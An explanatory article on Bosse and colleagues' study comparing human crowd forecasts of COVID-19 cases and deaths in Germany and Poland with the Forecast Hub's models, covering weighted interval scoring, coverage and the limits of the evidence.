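# Nikos Bosse's comparison of human crowd and model forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland

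## What did the study compare, and how were the forecasts made and scored?

In the autumn of 2020, as the second wave of COVID-19 reached Germany and Poland, more than a dozen research teams published weekly forecasts of the cases and deaths that the two countries would report. Nearly all of the forecasts came from computer models, but one came from a small group of people who opened a web app each week, looked at the recent numbers and entered what they expected next. Nikos Bosse, a doctoral student at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, had built the app, and he and his colleagues also ran two epidemiological models. *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) found that the people forecast cases better than the models did, while a combined forecast from the other teams' models did better on deaths.

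Bosse and colleagues wanted to know what an epidemiological model adds to the judgement of the researcher who builds it. Such a model turns assumptions about how a disease spreads into numbers, and it takes a long time to build. The researcher chooses its structure and assumptions, and commonly revises it if the output seems implausible, so its forecasts already contain a good deal of personal opinion. It might therefore be possible to skip the model and ask the researcher for a forecast directly. Bosse and colleagues compared only predictive accuracy, and set aside other reasons for having a model, such as reproducibility and a better understanding of how the disease spreads. They also left out projections, which describe what would happen if conditions stayed as they are, because nobody can fairly score a projection against what did happen.

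Bosse and his colleagues knew of one earlier study that directly compared human and model forecasts of an epidemic. In *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting*, Farrow, Brooks and colleagues (2017) asked volunteers to draw the rest of the US flu season's curve by hand. There were 48 volunteers in 2014–15 and 23 the year after. The median of their drawings was more accurate than each of four statistical systems more than half the time, most clearly for the next one to four weeks. The statistical systems mostly gave better probabilities for the height and timing of the season's peak.

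Farrow and colleagues also had 12 experts forecast the spread of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus then new to the Americas. Bosse and colleagues summarise that result as people doing slightly worse than the models, but the evidence for this is thin. Farrow and colleagues reported no direct comparison with a model for chikungunya. They reported only that their entry was not among the six winners of a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, and that they had heard it ranked in the top quarter. According to Del Valle, McMahon and colleagues (2018), in *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge*, 38 entrants reached the final evaluation, and the judges marked methodology as well as numerical accuracy. So the human forecast probably came ninth or better, and missing a prize is weak evidence about its accuracy.

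In the flu study, each volunteer drew a single curve and could not say how sure they were of it. Farrow and colleagues built a probability distribution from the differences between the curves. They recognized that if everyone thinks there is a 60% chance that next week will look like this week, everyone draws the same curve, and the distribution comes out very narrow even though nobody is confident. Bosse and colleagues instead asked each person for a full distribution.

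### The Forecast Hub's task

The people and the models had to answer the same questions in the same format, which the German and Polish COVID-19 Forecast Hub already supplied. The Hub collected weekly forecasts of the same quantities from many teams, then published and combined them. The school and many of the forecasters were in London, but the study covered Germany and Poland. In *Crowd forecasting Covid-19*, a post written while the project was running, Bosse says these countries were chosen because the human forecasts could compete there directly with a range of computer models.

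*A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2021) sets out the Hub's rules. (Johannes Bracher also co-authored the Bosse study.) Every Monday, teams forecast the national number of cases and deaths for each of the next four weeks. They could use any data available by midnight and had until 3 p.m. on Tuesday to submit. Bosse and colleagues took part in 21 rounds, from 12 October 2020 to 1 March 2021.

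The Hub's weeks ran from Sunday to Saturday, so a "one week ahead" forecast covered a week that had begun the day before and would end in five days. The other three horizons were 12, 19 and 26 days. Bracher and colleagues had more faith in the first two horizons than in the last two, because case numbers three or four weeks out depend on restrictions that a government may not have announced yet. Most models in the Hub did not try to anticipate such changes, but people using the app could.

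The forecasts were of the number of cases or deaths that the authorities would report, so someone who knew exactly how many people were catching the virus could still have missed by a wide margin. On 24 November 2020, Poland added 22,000 cases from earlier weeks to its record. Germany had tightened its testing criteria earlier that month.

Each forecast was a probability distribution, submitted as 23 quantiles. The 0.95 quantile, for example, is the number that the forecaster thinks the outcome has a 95% chance of staying below. Together with the 0.05 quantile, it forms a 90% prediction interval. The 23 quantiles give a median and eleven prediction intervals, ranging from 10% to 98%. Forecasting two quantities in two countries at four horizons took sixteen distributions a week, or 368 numbers, which was too many to expect volunteers to type in by hand.

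### From the app to the crowd forecast

In the app, participants saw the past weekly counts, which they could switch to a logarithmic scale, next to a default forecast. The default repeated the last observed value for all four weeks, with a log-normal distribution around it. This distribution is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, so it cannot go below zero and stretches further upwards than downwards. Its width was the same at every horizon and came from the standard deviation of the last four weekly changes in the logarithm of the count.

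The standard deviation in that formula measures how much the weekly changes differed from one another, not how large they were. After four weeks of steady 20% growth, the changes would have been almost identical, so anyone who accepted the default would have submitted an overconfident forecast, with almost no width and a centre that was too low.

Participants then moved the median and changed the width, either on the figure or by entering numbers. They could also replace the log-normal with another distribution. The app showed data from Our World in Data, including reported cases and deaths and the number of tests. From 26 November the team also posted short weekly reports on its website with past forecasts and their scores. Several participants told Bosse that feedback had helped them stop making simple mistakes, though he had no rigorous way to check this. His example was making the forecast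 for the fourth week no more uncertain than the one for the first, as the default forecast did.

Entries closed at noon on Tuesday, and the team asked people to use only information available by Monday night. If someone submitted twice, the later version counted. The team excluded anyone who forecast fewer than two targets from that round, to keep out visitors who were just trying the app. A few times, it also deleted obvious errors, such as forecasts of zero everywhere. The software converted each remaining distribution into the 23 quantiles.

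The crowd forecast was the unweighted average of the individual forecasts at each quantile. If three people put their 0.9 quantile at 120, 150 and 180, the crowd's 0.9 quantile was 150. Bosse considered using a median or weighting forecasters by past performance, but decided against both because he had few forecasters and many did not take part every week.

The crowd forecast averaged people's quantiles, so its uncertainty came from the confidence each person stated, and disagreement between people did not widen it. Suppose one person's 90% interval runs from 90 to 110 and another's from 190 to 210. The averaged interval runs from 140 to 160, which is as narrow as each of theirs and contains no number that either thought likely. Farrow and colleagues had instead taken all their uncertainty from disagreement between people.

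### Who the crowd was

The human crowd was small. Over the 21 rounds, Bosse and colleagues received forecasts from 32 people, 17 of whom described themselves as experts in forecasting or epidemiology. The number of forecasters per target ranged from 2 to 10, with a median of 6. Most people submitted only once, and the mean number of submissions per person was 4.7 (median 1). Only two people took part every week, and both co-wrote the study.

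The two authors made 42 of the about 150 submissions (32 people, with a mean of 4.7 each). For a target with six forecasters, they supplied a third of an unweighted average. Where there were only two forecasters, the crowd was presumably just the two authors.

The team recruited participants mainly within the school's Centre for the Mathematical Modelling of Infectious Diseases, and beyond it through personal invitations and social media. In his doctoral thesis (2024), Bosse calls the recruitment "very ad hoc" and the sample unrepresentative, and suggests that the study may be better read as a case study of one emergency response. He also doubts the expert label, because the question about expertise was broad and nobody checked the answers. Most participants lived in the UK and may not have followed German and Polish affairs closely. By Bosse's account, they each spent little more than a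 few minutes a week on their forecasts, which makes their results more impressive than those of a team that had spent months on a model, or at least much quicker to produce.

### The rival forecasts

Bosse and colleagues compared the crowd forecast with three others:

- The renewal model derived new infections from past infections and the effective reproduction number (R_t, the average number of people whom someone infected at time t goes on to infect), which it held constant into the future.
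- The convolution model, which forecast deaths only, derived them from earlier reported cases, a delay and a fatality ratio.
- The Hub ensemble combined the models of the other teams by taking, at each of the 23 levels, the median of their quantiles.

The Hub's official weekly ensemble included both the crowd forecast and the renewal model, so comparing the crowd with it would have meant comparing the crowd partly with itself. Bosse and colleagues therefore recomputed the ensemble afterwards without their own submissions. This left about five models on average, compared with about seven in the official version. The Hub's models ranged from simulations of individual people moving between cities to simple extrapolations of the recent trend. Not every team covered both countries or supplied all 23 quantiles.

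The Hub ensemble is also the fairest of the three comparisons for the crowd forecast. Combined forecasts usually beat the individual forecasts that go into them, and the crowd forecast combined predictions from about six people. Some of its advantage over the renewal model, which is a single model, may have come from averaging alone. Averaging is a much weaker explanation for any advantage over the Hub ensemble, which combined a similar number of forecasts.

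Bosse and colleagues scored case forecasts over the whole period. The convolution model did not join until December, so they scored death forecasts only from 14 December onwards to give every forecaster the same death targets. This gave 42 case outcomes (21 rounds in two countries) and 24 death outcomes at each horizon.

### The weighted interval score

A forecast made of 23 quantiles needs a score that takes account of all of them. Bosse and colleagues used the weighted interval score (WIS), as the Hub did. It is a penalty, so lower is better. It starts from a single prediction interval with lower end *l* and upper end *u*, which should contain the outcome *y* with probability 1 − α. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1. The interval score is

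$$IS_\alpha = (u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l - y)\,\mathbf{1}(y < l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y - u)\,\mathbf{1}(y > u)$$

The first term is the width of the interval. The symbol **1**( ) equals one if the condition in the brackets holds and zero otherwise, so at most one of the other two terms applies, and only if the outcome fell outside. The WIS combines the scores of K intervals with the distance between the outcome and the median *m*:

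$$WIS = \frac{1}{K + 0.5}\left(\frac{1}{2}\,|y - m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_k}{2}\, IS_{\alpha_k}\right)$$

The study used K = 11 intervals. The weights make the score easy to interpret because α/2 cancels the penalty factor 2/α, so each interval adds α/2 times its width plus the distance by which the outcome missed it.

Suppose two forecasts, A and B, each have a median of 100 and just two intervals, and the outcome is 130. Forecast A has a 50% interval from 90 to 115 and a 90% interval from 70 to 150. Forecast B is much more confident, with a 50% interval from 95 to 105 and a 90% interval from 88 to 113.

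| Part of the score | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Half the distance from the median | 15 | 15 |
| 50% interval: a quarter of the width, plus the miss | 6.25 + 15 = 21.25 | 2.5 + 25 = 27.5 |
| 90% interval: a twentieth of the width, plus the miss | 4 + 0 = 4 | 1.25 + 17 = 18.25 |
| Sum | 40.25 | 60.75 |
| WIS (sum divided by 2.5) | 16.1 | 24.3 |

The two medians were equally wrong, but B's score is about 50% worse because its forecast was narrower. A narrower forecast scores better when it is right. If the outcome had been 102, B would have scored 1.9 and A 4.5. The WIS is a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters who want the lowest average score do best to report the distribution they believe in. The score is the sum of a part for width and parts for predicting too low or too high. A's 16.1 consists of 4.1 for width and 12 for predicting too low.

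The score is measured in cases or deaths, depending on which is being forecast. A 10% miss in a week with 150,000 cases therefore counts ten times as much as a 10% miss in a week with 15,000, and a few weeks near the peak of a wave can dominate the average score.

A raw WIS is hard to interpret, so Bosse and colleagues mostly report a relative WIS. This is a forecaster's mean WIS divided by the Hub ensemble's mean WIS on the same targets, so a value below 1 means the forecaster did better than the ensemble. If forecast B were the crowd's, forecast A were the Hub ensemble's, and this were the only target, the crowd's relative WIS would be 24.3 divided by 16.1, or about 1.5.

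They also report coverage, the share of outcomes that fell inside a given prediction interval. Over many forecasts, 90% intervals should contain about 90% of the outcomes. If they contain far fewer, the forecaster was overconfident. Coverage alone doesn't measure forecast quality, since anyone can reach 100% with very wide intervals. But it helps explain a WIS, because a forecaster with good medians and overly narrow intervals can score about the same as one with worse medians and well-calibrated intervals.

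### How separate were the people from the models?

This design compares the forecasts fairly, but it may not be a fair comparison of human judgement with modelling. Bosse writes in his thesis that the approach was "likely flawed" for that purpose.

Some of the people who designed the two models also forecast in the crowd, and others did not. Bosse thinks the comparison would have been fairer with either complete overlap or none. Complete overlap would have let the study measure what a modeller gains by using a model, while no overlap would at least have made the two sides independent. But the group was so small that requiring either might have left only one or two forecasters on some dates.

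Participants could also consult any model before forecasting. Many worked at a centre for infectious disease modelling, and the Hub displayed its teams' forecasts on a public dashboard. Nobody recorded what participants had consulted, so there is no way to tell how much epidemiological models influenced the crowd forecast.

The models also involved human judgement. Bosse and colleagues meant their two models to run with as little human intervention as possible, and they did not correct the output or refine the models in light of past scores. The thesis calls the models "minimally-tuned", a term it also describes as "very vague". On 9 November 2020, four weeks in, the team changed the date from which the renewal model held R_t constant, because the new setting gave steadier estimates. The change was small and sensible, but it still relied on a modeller's judgement. The Hub ensemble is even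 further from pure modelling, since other teams were free to adjust their models as they saw fit. If the crowd forecast beat that ensemble, this may be partly because a forecaster had looked at a model before entering a prediction in the app.

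## Why did the crowd beat the models on cases, and how firm is that result?

On cases, the crowd forecast had a lower average penalty than both the Hub ensemble and the renewal model at every horizon. Bosse and colleagues focus on forecasts two weeks ahead, because earlier work had found that case forecasts were poor beyond that, but the crowd's lead was largest at four weeks. Bosse's doctoral thesis, *Navigating Uncertainty* (2024), reprints the study's full score tables, which give the relative WIS values below. Lower is better, and the Hub ensemble's value is always 1.

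| Horizon | Crowd forecast | Renewal model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 2 weeks | 0.89 | 1.40 |
| 3 weeks | 0.81 | 1.51 |
| 4 weeks | 0.70 | 1.64 |

For forecasts two weeks ahead, the average penalty was 16,200 cases for the crowd, 18,300 for the Hub ensemble and 25,600 for the renewal model. The crowd's scores also varied the least. Their standard deviation was 24% below the ensemble's, while the renewal model's was 54% above it. The ranking depended heavily on how well each forecaster avoided very large errors.

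### Why the renewal model overshot

The renewal model works out each day's new infections from those of the previous 15 days:

$$I_t = R_t \sum_{\tau=1}^{15} w(\tau)\, I_{t-\tau}$$

I_t is the number of new infections on day t, and w(τ) is the share of a person's onward infections that happen τ days after they caught the virus. These shares add up to one. If 10,000 people had caught the virus on each of the past 15 days and R_t were 1.2, the model would put today's infections at 12,000. The generation time, which is the average gap between one infection and the next, was 3.6 days. To get from infections to reported cases, the model added an incubation period of about five days and a delay for testing and reporting.

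To forecast cases, the model kept R_t at its last estimated value, apart from a correction for people who had already had the virus. In practice, this continued the latest exponential trend.

Suppose R_t is 1.2 on the day of the forecast. The model predicts that after six generations, or about three weeks, infections will have grown by a factor of 1.2⁶, or 3.0. If new restrictions immediately bring the true value down to 0.9, infections will instead fall to 0.9⁶, or 0.53, of their starting level. The forecast is then 5.6 times too high, even though the estimate of R_t was right on the day. In practice the estimate would probably be out of date too, since today's reported cases come from infections a week or more ago.

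A forecast of this kind is close to a projection. It does well while a trend lasts but badly when the trend breaks, and those errors grow the further ahead it forecasts. At four weeks ahead, overprediction accounted for 63,200 of the renewal model's average penalty of 91,700.

### The German peak of November 2020

Cases in Germany rose quickly through October 2020, and both the crowd forecast and the Hub ensemble were too low all month. The renewal model followed the growth slightly better. Other teams' forecasts differed widely. Those made on 19 October ranged from a return to the lower numbers of previous weeks to continued exponential growth, according to Bracher and colleagues.

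Case growth in Germany then stopped. A partial lockdown began on 2 November, and cases rose less in the week ending on 7 November than almost any model had predicted. All the forecasts that Bosse and colleagues compared missed the turn and were too high, with the renewal model overshooting the most. Once cases had peaked, the crowd adapted to the new trend fastest and the Hub ensemble slowest. The crowd also adapted fastest in Poland that month.

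Bosse and colleagues suggest that the human forecasters may have known about the lockdown and about Germany's stricter testing criteria, which would also have lowered reported cases. This is plausible, since news of the lockdown was out by 28 October and anyone forecasting on 2 November could have taken it into account. Many of the Hub's models could react only once a change had shown up in the data. The median of several models is also slow to change direction, because it moves only when the models in the middle do.

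But this explanation is a conjecture. Nobody asked the participants why they forecast what they did, and Bosse writes that he treated them "more or less as black boxes". There is also some evidence against it. Bracher and colleagues list three forecasts that adapted quickly to the flatter German curve. One was the crowd's, and the other two came from the renewal model and Epi1Ger, a model of the German epidemic that allows for undetected cases and reporting delays. Neither model took account of interventions, so it was possible to adapt quickly without information about them. The renewal model may have adapted faster partly because its modellers switched on 9 November from using the R_t from two weeks before the forecast date to using the latest one.

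The crowd may also have done well because people are wary of exponential growth and always draw a flatter curve than a model would. That habit would help at a peak even if they knew nothing about lockdowns. It would also make their forecasts too low when cases were rising, as the crowd's were in October and again in December. The published scores can't separate these two explanations, and both may be partly true.

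It is also unclear how much of the turn in reported cases reflected a change in infections. On 18 November the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, warned that case numbers for 9–15 November were only partly comparable with those of earlier weeks. A forecaster who expected the new testing rules to lower the count would have scored well without knowing anything about the spread of the virus.

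### Less overshoot and narrower intervals

Splitting the WIS into its parts shows where the crowd gained on the ensemble. The figures are average penalties, in cases.

| Part of the WIS | Crowd, 2 weeks | Ensemble, 2 weeks | Crowd, 4 weeks | Ensemble, 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 3,660 | 6,140 | 5,970 | 12,200 |
| Predicting too high | 6,600 | 8,410 | 17,600 | 31,300 |
| Predicting too low | 5,930 | 3,800 | 15,600 | 12,400 |
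| Total | 16,200 | 18,300 | 39,200 | 55,900 |

At two weeks, narrower forecasts lowered the crowd's error score by about 2,500 relative to the models, and less over-prediction lowered it by 1,800. More under-prediction raised it by 2,100, leaving a net lead of about 2,200. At four weeks, less over-prediction accounted for 13,700 of the crowd's total lead of 16,700.

The crowd's median forecasts were also, on average, 13% closer to the outcome than the ensemble's at two weeks and 26% closer at four, so narrow intervals alone can't explain the result.

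Still, the crowd's intervals were far too narrow. At two weeks, its 50% intervals contained 36% of the outcomes and its 90% intervals contained 55%. At four weeks, they contained 5% and 38%. There were 42 outcomes at each horizon, so the four-week 50% intervals contained only two. The models were overconfident too, but less so. At four weeks, the Hub ensemble's 50% and 90% intervals contained 24% and 52% of the outcomes, and the renewal model's contained 31% and 48%.

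The crowd's main mistake was to add too little uncertainty for the more distant weeks. Between the one-week and four-week forecasts, the average error of its medians grew more than fivefold, from 10,400 to 54,800 cases, while the part of its score that measures interval width slightly more than doubled. For the renewal model, that part grew about ninefold. The app's default forecast had a constant width, which may have encouraged the mistake, but people also made their intervals noticeably narrower than the default.

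The crowd beat the models on cases even though this overconfidence worsened its scores. Widening every four-week 50% interval by 1,000 cases at each end would have added 2,000 to the interval score. But the score penalises each miss at this level by four times its distance from the interval, and about 95% of outcomes were misses, so the penalty for misses would have fallen by roughly 3,800. Bosse and colleagues suggest widening human forecasts in this way after people submit them.

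### Autumn and winter

In the last twelve rounds, the crowd and the Hub ensemble were practically level on cases beyond one week ahead. The crowd's relative WIS was 0.74 at one week, 0.99 at two, 1.00 at three and 0.95 at four. Bosse and colleagues scored cases separately for this period because the death scores start only on 14 December. They reported that results "remained broadly unchanged", but their tables show a big change from the full period.

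The study doesn't give separate scores for the first nine rounds, but they can be calculated from the published averages. At two weeks, the crowd's mean WIS was 16,200 over all 42 forecasts and 10,700 over the 24 from the last twelve rounds, so the other 18 must have averaged about 23,500. The same calculation gives 28,300 for the Hub ensemble, so the crowd's relative WIS was 0.83. In the table below, the values for the first nine rounds are calculated this way, and those for the last twelve are published.

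| Horizon | Crowd, first 9 rounds | Crowd, last 12 rounds | Renewal model, first 9 rounds | Renewal model, last 12 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.43 |
| 2 weeks | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 2.31 |
| 3 weeks | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 2.19 |
| 4 weeks | 0.61 | 0.95 | 1.59 | 1.77 |

The Hub's own evaluation covers the same nine rounds, so we can check the two-week figure against it. Bracher and colleagues report a mean WIS for the crowd of 22,157 in Germany and 24,980 in Poland, an average of about 23,600.

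For forecasts two, three and four weeks ahead, at least 95% of the crowd's total advantage over the Hub ensemble came from the first nine rounds, when cases in both countries surged and then peaked. In the later rounds, the crowd's medians at these horizons were 5% to 10% further from the outcome than the ensemble's, and the crowd matched the ensemble overall only because its intervals were narrower. The one-week result is much firmer, since the crowd was clearly ahead in both periods.

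The crowd's lead over the renewal model held up better, except at one week ahead in the autumn, when the renewal model was the best of the three. Overshooting at peaks fits the table's results at longer horizons, but it fits less well at two weeks, where the renewal model did slightly better than the Hub ensemble in the autumn and fell far behind only in the winter. Bosse and colleagues point to the Christmas holidays as a possible reason. The model used daily counts, which jump around when offices close, while people looking at weekly totals would hardly have noticed the jumps. The model's German forecasts in January were first much too low and then much too high.

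### How much evidence is there?

Bosse and colleagues report no significance test, and one would be hard to do well because the scores were highly skewed, with a few very bad forecasts dominating the averages. For forecasts four weeks ahead, the standard deviation of the Hub ensemble's scores was 73,700 over the whole period but 25,000 in the last twelve rounds.

The 42 outcomes were also far from independent. Four-week forecasts made on successive Mondays can all miss the same turning point, and the wave peaked in Germany and Poland at around the same time. The crowd's large lead at four weeks therefore comes mostly from how a handful of people handled one wave in two neighbouring countries. Bosse notes that, in general, such correlation shrinks the effective sample, and he asks how far to trust significance tests on forecasts. In his thesis, he describes the result more cautiously than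 the paper does, writing that human forecasts "generally performed on par" with the ensemble, slightly better on cases and slightly worse on deaths.

The crowd's lead also depends on which models it is compared with. In the evaluation by Bracher and colleagues, Epi1Ger beat the crowd in Germany in the autumn, with a mean WIS of 5,709 against 8,781 at one week and 21,058 against 22,157 at two. The Hub's next evaluation, *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bracher, Wolffram and colleagues, 2022), covered forecasts from January to March 2021, including four rounds after the Bosse study ended. The official ensemble beat the crowd on cases at one and two weeks in both countries, by between 3% and 14%. That ensemble included the crowd forecast, so this isn't a comparison of the crowd with models alone, but it gives little reason to think that people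 had a lasting advantage.

The ensemble also forecast cases poorly three and four weeks ahead. Over the Hub's two evaluation periods combined, the official version did no better than a baseline that repeated the last observed number of cases, so the crowd's 30% advantage over the ensemble at four weeks is less impressive than it sounds.

The crowd's two-week-ahead forecasts beat the no-change baseline by 13% to 29% in both countries and both periods. The app's default forecast also repeated the last observation, so people's changes to it were improvements overall.

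### Would a different scale change the result?

The WIS measures errors in numbers of cases, while epidemics grow and shrink in proportion to their size. Suppose one forecaster expects cases to stay at 20,000 a week, but they triple to 60,000. Another expects 150,000 cases to triple to 450,000, but they stay level. Each was wrong by a factor of three, but the first missed by 40,000 cases and the second by 300,000. Plain WIS therefore penalizes overshooting a peak much more than missing the start of a rise, even though an early warning may be more useful to a health ministry.

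For the same starting number of cases, a growth rate that is too high also produces a larger error than one that is too low by the same amount. If cases stay at 100,000, a forecast that predicts growth by a factor of 1.2 in each of six generations is off by 199,000, while one that predicts shrinkage by the same factor is off by only 67,000.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose taking the logarithm of both the forecast and the outcome before scoring. If cases start at y₀ and grow at an average rate r for a time t, they reach y₀e^{rt}. A forecast based on a different rate r̂ gives y₀e^{r̂t}, and the distance between the logarithms is

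$$|\log \hat{y} - \log y| = t\,|\hat{r} - r|$$

The starting number cancels out, leaving only the error in the growth rate multiplied by the time. The two forecasters who were wrong by a factor of three now get the same penalty, about 1.1.

To test the effect of scoring on the log scale, Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, the successor to the German and Polish one, across 32 countries. The order of the models mostly stayed the same for a single forecast but changed considerably when scores were averaged over many forecasts, although the Hub's ensemble stayed on top. The log scale has drawbacks, including erratic scores when counts are close to zero, and some researchers think large outbreaks should count for more because they matter most for public health. Bosse and colleagues recommend using it alongside the usual scale.

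The idea of scoring forecasts on the log scale came partly from the German and Polish study, where Bosse had noticed that a few outliers dominated the averages and that the WIS penalty for missing a rise from low numbers was small. But Bosse says in his thesis that he never scored that study's forecasts on the log scale and doesn't know what the result would have been. In his later UK study, the ensemble scored slightly better than the human forecasts on the usual scale and slightly worse on the log scale.

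Scoring on the log scale would probably have reduced the crowd's lead on cases in Germany and Poland. Much of that lead came from overshooting less when case numbers were high, and the log scale would give those errors less weight. It would probably give more weight to the crowd's penalty for predicting too low, which was already larger than the ensemble's at every horizon. The renewal model would probably have gained, since it followed the growth in October and December better than the others. The code and all the forecasts are public, so someone could still test this.

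## Why did the combined models beat the crowd on deaths?

The Hub ensemble beat the crowd forecast on deaths at every horizon in both countries. The relative WIS values below come from the full score tables of Bosse and colleagues, scaled so that the Hub ensemble is 1.

| Horizon | Crowd forecast | Convolution model | Renewal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| 2 weeks | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.79 |
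| 3 weeks | 1.30 | 1.70 | 2.27 |
| 4 weeks | 1.17 | 1.80 | 2.26 |

Two weeks ahead, the average penalty was 292 deaths for the Hub ensemble, 357 for the convolution model, 368 for the crowd and 524 for the renewal model. Models did not generally beat the crowd on deaths. The crowd beat the renewal model at all four horizons and the convolution model at three and four weeks. At one and two weeks, the crowd's penalty was only 3% to 4% higher than the convolution model's.

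### Cases as an early sign of deaths

People who die of COVID-19 have usually tested positive days or weeks earlier, so a change in cases helps to predict a later change in deaths. Most case forecasts had no such early sign to work from. According to Bracher and colleagues, turning points were easier to anticipate in deaths than in cases because cases are a leading indicator of deaths.

An evaluation of forecasts from early 2021 gives an idea of how much a leading indicator helps. Its simple baseline continued the latest weekly growth or decline if the last three numbers had steadily risen or fallen, and otherwise predicted no change. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the Hub's official ensemble beat this baseline by 13% in Germany and 27% in Poland on cases, and by 54% and 52% on deaths.

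The crowd beat the same baseline on deaths by about a third in each country, and beat a forecast of no change by a similar margin. This suggests that people looked at more than the recent curve of deaths, probably including the case numbers in the app.

### How the convolution model used cases

The convolution model turns the link between cases and deaths into a formula. Leaving out an adjustment for the day of the week, the number of deaths it expects on day t is

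$$E[D_t] = \alpha \sum_{\tau=0}^{30} \xi(\tau)\, C_{t-\tau}$$

C_{t−τ} is the number of cases reported τ days earlier, and ξ(τ) is the share of deaths that come τ days after the case report. The fatality ratio α is the share of reported cases that end in death. If a country had reported 20,000 cases a day for the past month and α were 1%, the model would predict 200 deaths a day. The model re-estimated α and the delay for every forecast by fitting them to the last three weeks of data.

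The model's starting assumption about the delay was a log-normal distribution with parameters 2.5 and 0.47, cut off at 30 days. Half of all deaths then follow within about 12 days of the case report. This is enough to work out how much of a death forecast rests on cases that the authorities had already reported. Let F(h) be the probability, before the cut-off, that the delay is shorter than h days. If case numbers are level, the share for a forecast h days ahead is

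$$\frac{F(30) - F(h)}{F(30)}, \qquad F(h) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln h - 2.5}{0.47}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 12 days, F(12) is 0.487 and F(30) is 0.972, which gives 50%. The rest of the forecast depends on cases that the model still has to predict. The last column below shows how far the death forecast would be off if the predicted cases were twice as high as the true ones.

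| Horizon | Last day of the target week | Share resting on reported cases | Error in deaths if predicted cases are twice too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5 days ahead | 97% | 3% |
| 2 weeks | 12 days ahead | 50% | 50% |
| 3 weeks | 19 days ahead | 15% | 85% |
| 4 weeks | 26 days ahead | 3% | 97% |

These shares are for the last day of each target week, and earlier days depend more on reported cases. The average share over the whole week is about three quarters for the second week, just over a quarter for the third and 7% for the fourth.

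The convolution model used the renewal model's forecasts of future cases. These case forecasts had roughly twice the Hub ensemble's penalty beyond one week ahead during this period. That explains why the convolution model nearly matched the ensemble on deaths at one week but fell far behind at three and four weeks.

The renewal model did not use case counts to forecast deaths. It estimated a separate R_t from death counts and held it constant. But most people who die caught the virus two weeks or more before their death is recorded, so this R_t described how the virus had been spreading weeks earlier. When cases changed direction, the forecast could not reflect this until deaths did too.

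The two models came from the same software and handled daily reporting in the same way, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of what case data add. The convolution model's penalty was 14% lower than the renewal model's at one week, 32% lower at two, 25% at three and 20% at four.

### Where the crowd went wrong

The crowd consistently predicted too many deaths. Two weeks ahead, its penalty for predicting too high was 160 deaths, about three times the ensemble's 52. That difference of 108 is larger than the gap of 76 between their total scores because the crowd's narrower intervals and slightly smaller penalty for predicting too low offset part of it. At the other horizons, the crowd's penalty for predicting too high was also between 2.5 and 3.5 times the ensemble's.

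Some of these errors date from January 2021. Early that month, the forecasts showed German deaths starting to fall two to three weeks before they did. Bosse and colleagues suspect that incomplete case reporting over Christmas contributed. When deaths kept rising, the crowd and the renewal model over-corrected, predicting too many deaths for the following weeks. The Hub ensemble captured the eventual fall well, and the convolution model did almost as well. A forecaster who works mainly from cases has less reason to revise a forecast after one surprising week of deaths.

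The Hub ensemble also captured the December peak in Polish deaths, and may even have predicted it in advance, while the crowd and the renewal model missed it. This may have had little effect on the scores, because the first two-week-ahead death forecast that Bosse and colleagues scored was for the week ending on 26 December.

The ensemble also estimated uncertainty better than the crowd. At two weeks, its 50% intervals contained 62% of the outcomes and its 90% intervals contained 96%, and both covered at least their stated share at every horizon. The crowd's two-week intervals contained 38% and 75%. The crowd was still overconfident about deaths, but its coverage didn't drop sharply at longer horizons as it had for cases. At four weeks, its 50% intervals still contained 38% of the outcomes for deaths, compared with 5% for cases.

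### Did people misjudge the link between cases and deaths?

Bosse and colleagues suggest that people may be good at foreseeing trends that are hard to model, but bad at judging exactly how cases translate into deaths. This is plausible because a person doing the convolution model's calculation would have to weight a month of daily case numbers by the delay between cases and deaths, then multiply the result by a fatality ratio. Participants spent only a few minutes a week on all their forecasts.

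Bosse is more sceptical in his thesis, where he says this story "seems compelling, which is exactly why we should treat it with caution". With so few studies and such small samples, he sees a high risk of overinterpreting noise, and his later UK study did not confirm the pattern. The two-week gap of 76 deaths is based on only 24 outcomes and is small next to the standard deviations of the scores, 385 for the ensemble and 442 for the crowd.

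The convolution model's record is another reason for doubt, because the model had the link between cases and deaths built in and still did only slightly better than the crowd at one and two weeks. It also erred in the opposite direction, and its penalty for predicting too low at two weeks was twice the crowd's.

The Hub's individual models didn't do especially well on deaths either. In the Hub's evaluations of autumn 2020 and early 2021, the crowd always placed in the top three for two-week-ahead deaths in both countries, among individual entries with full probability distributions. It narrowly came first in Germany in the autumn. In early 2021 it came third of ten in Germany and third of nine in Poland.

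Much of the ensemble's advantage on deaths therefore seems to come from combining models whose errors partly cancelled out. The crowd forecast also combined individual predictions, but its members looked at the same charts and started from the same default forecast. Their errors may therefore have been more alike, though nobody has tested this.

The explanation that Bosse and colleagues prefer would be easier to test. Someone could feed the crowd's case forecasts into the convolution model. If the resulting death forecasts were better than the ones people entered, people probably misjudged the link between cases and deaths.

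### Cases and deaths over the same weeks

The study's headline relative WIS at two weeks is 0.89 for cases, scored over all 21 rounds, and 1.26 for deaths, scored over only the last twelve. The death scores begin on 14 December because a software bug affected the convolution model's first forecast a week earlier. Some table captions give 21 December instead. This is probably a mistake, since other tables list the same death scores under 14 December, and the coverage percentages fit 24 outcomes but not the 22 that a later start would leave.

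Over the same twelve rounds, the crowd's relative WIS on cases at two weeks was 0.99, so it did about as well as the ensemble on cases but worse on deaths. Relative to the ensemble, the crowd also did worse on deaths than on cases at the other three horizons.

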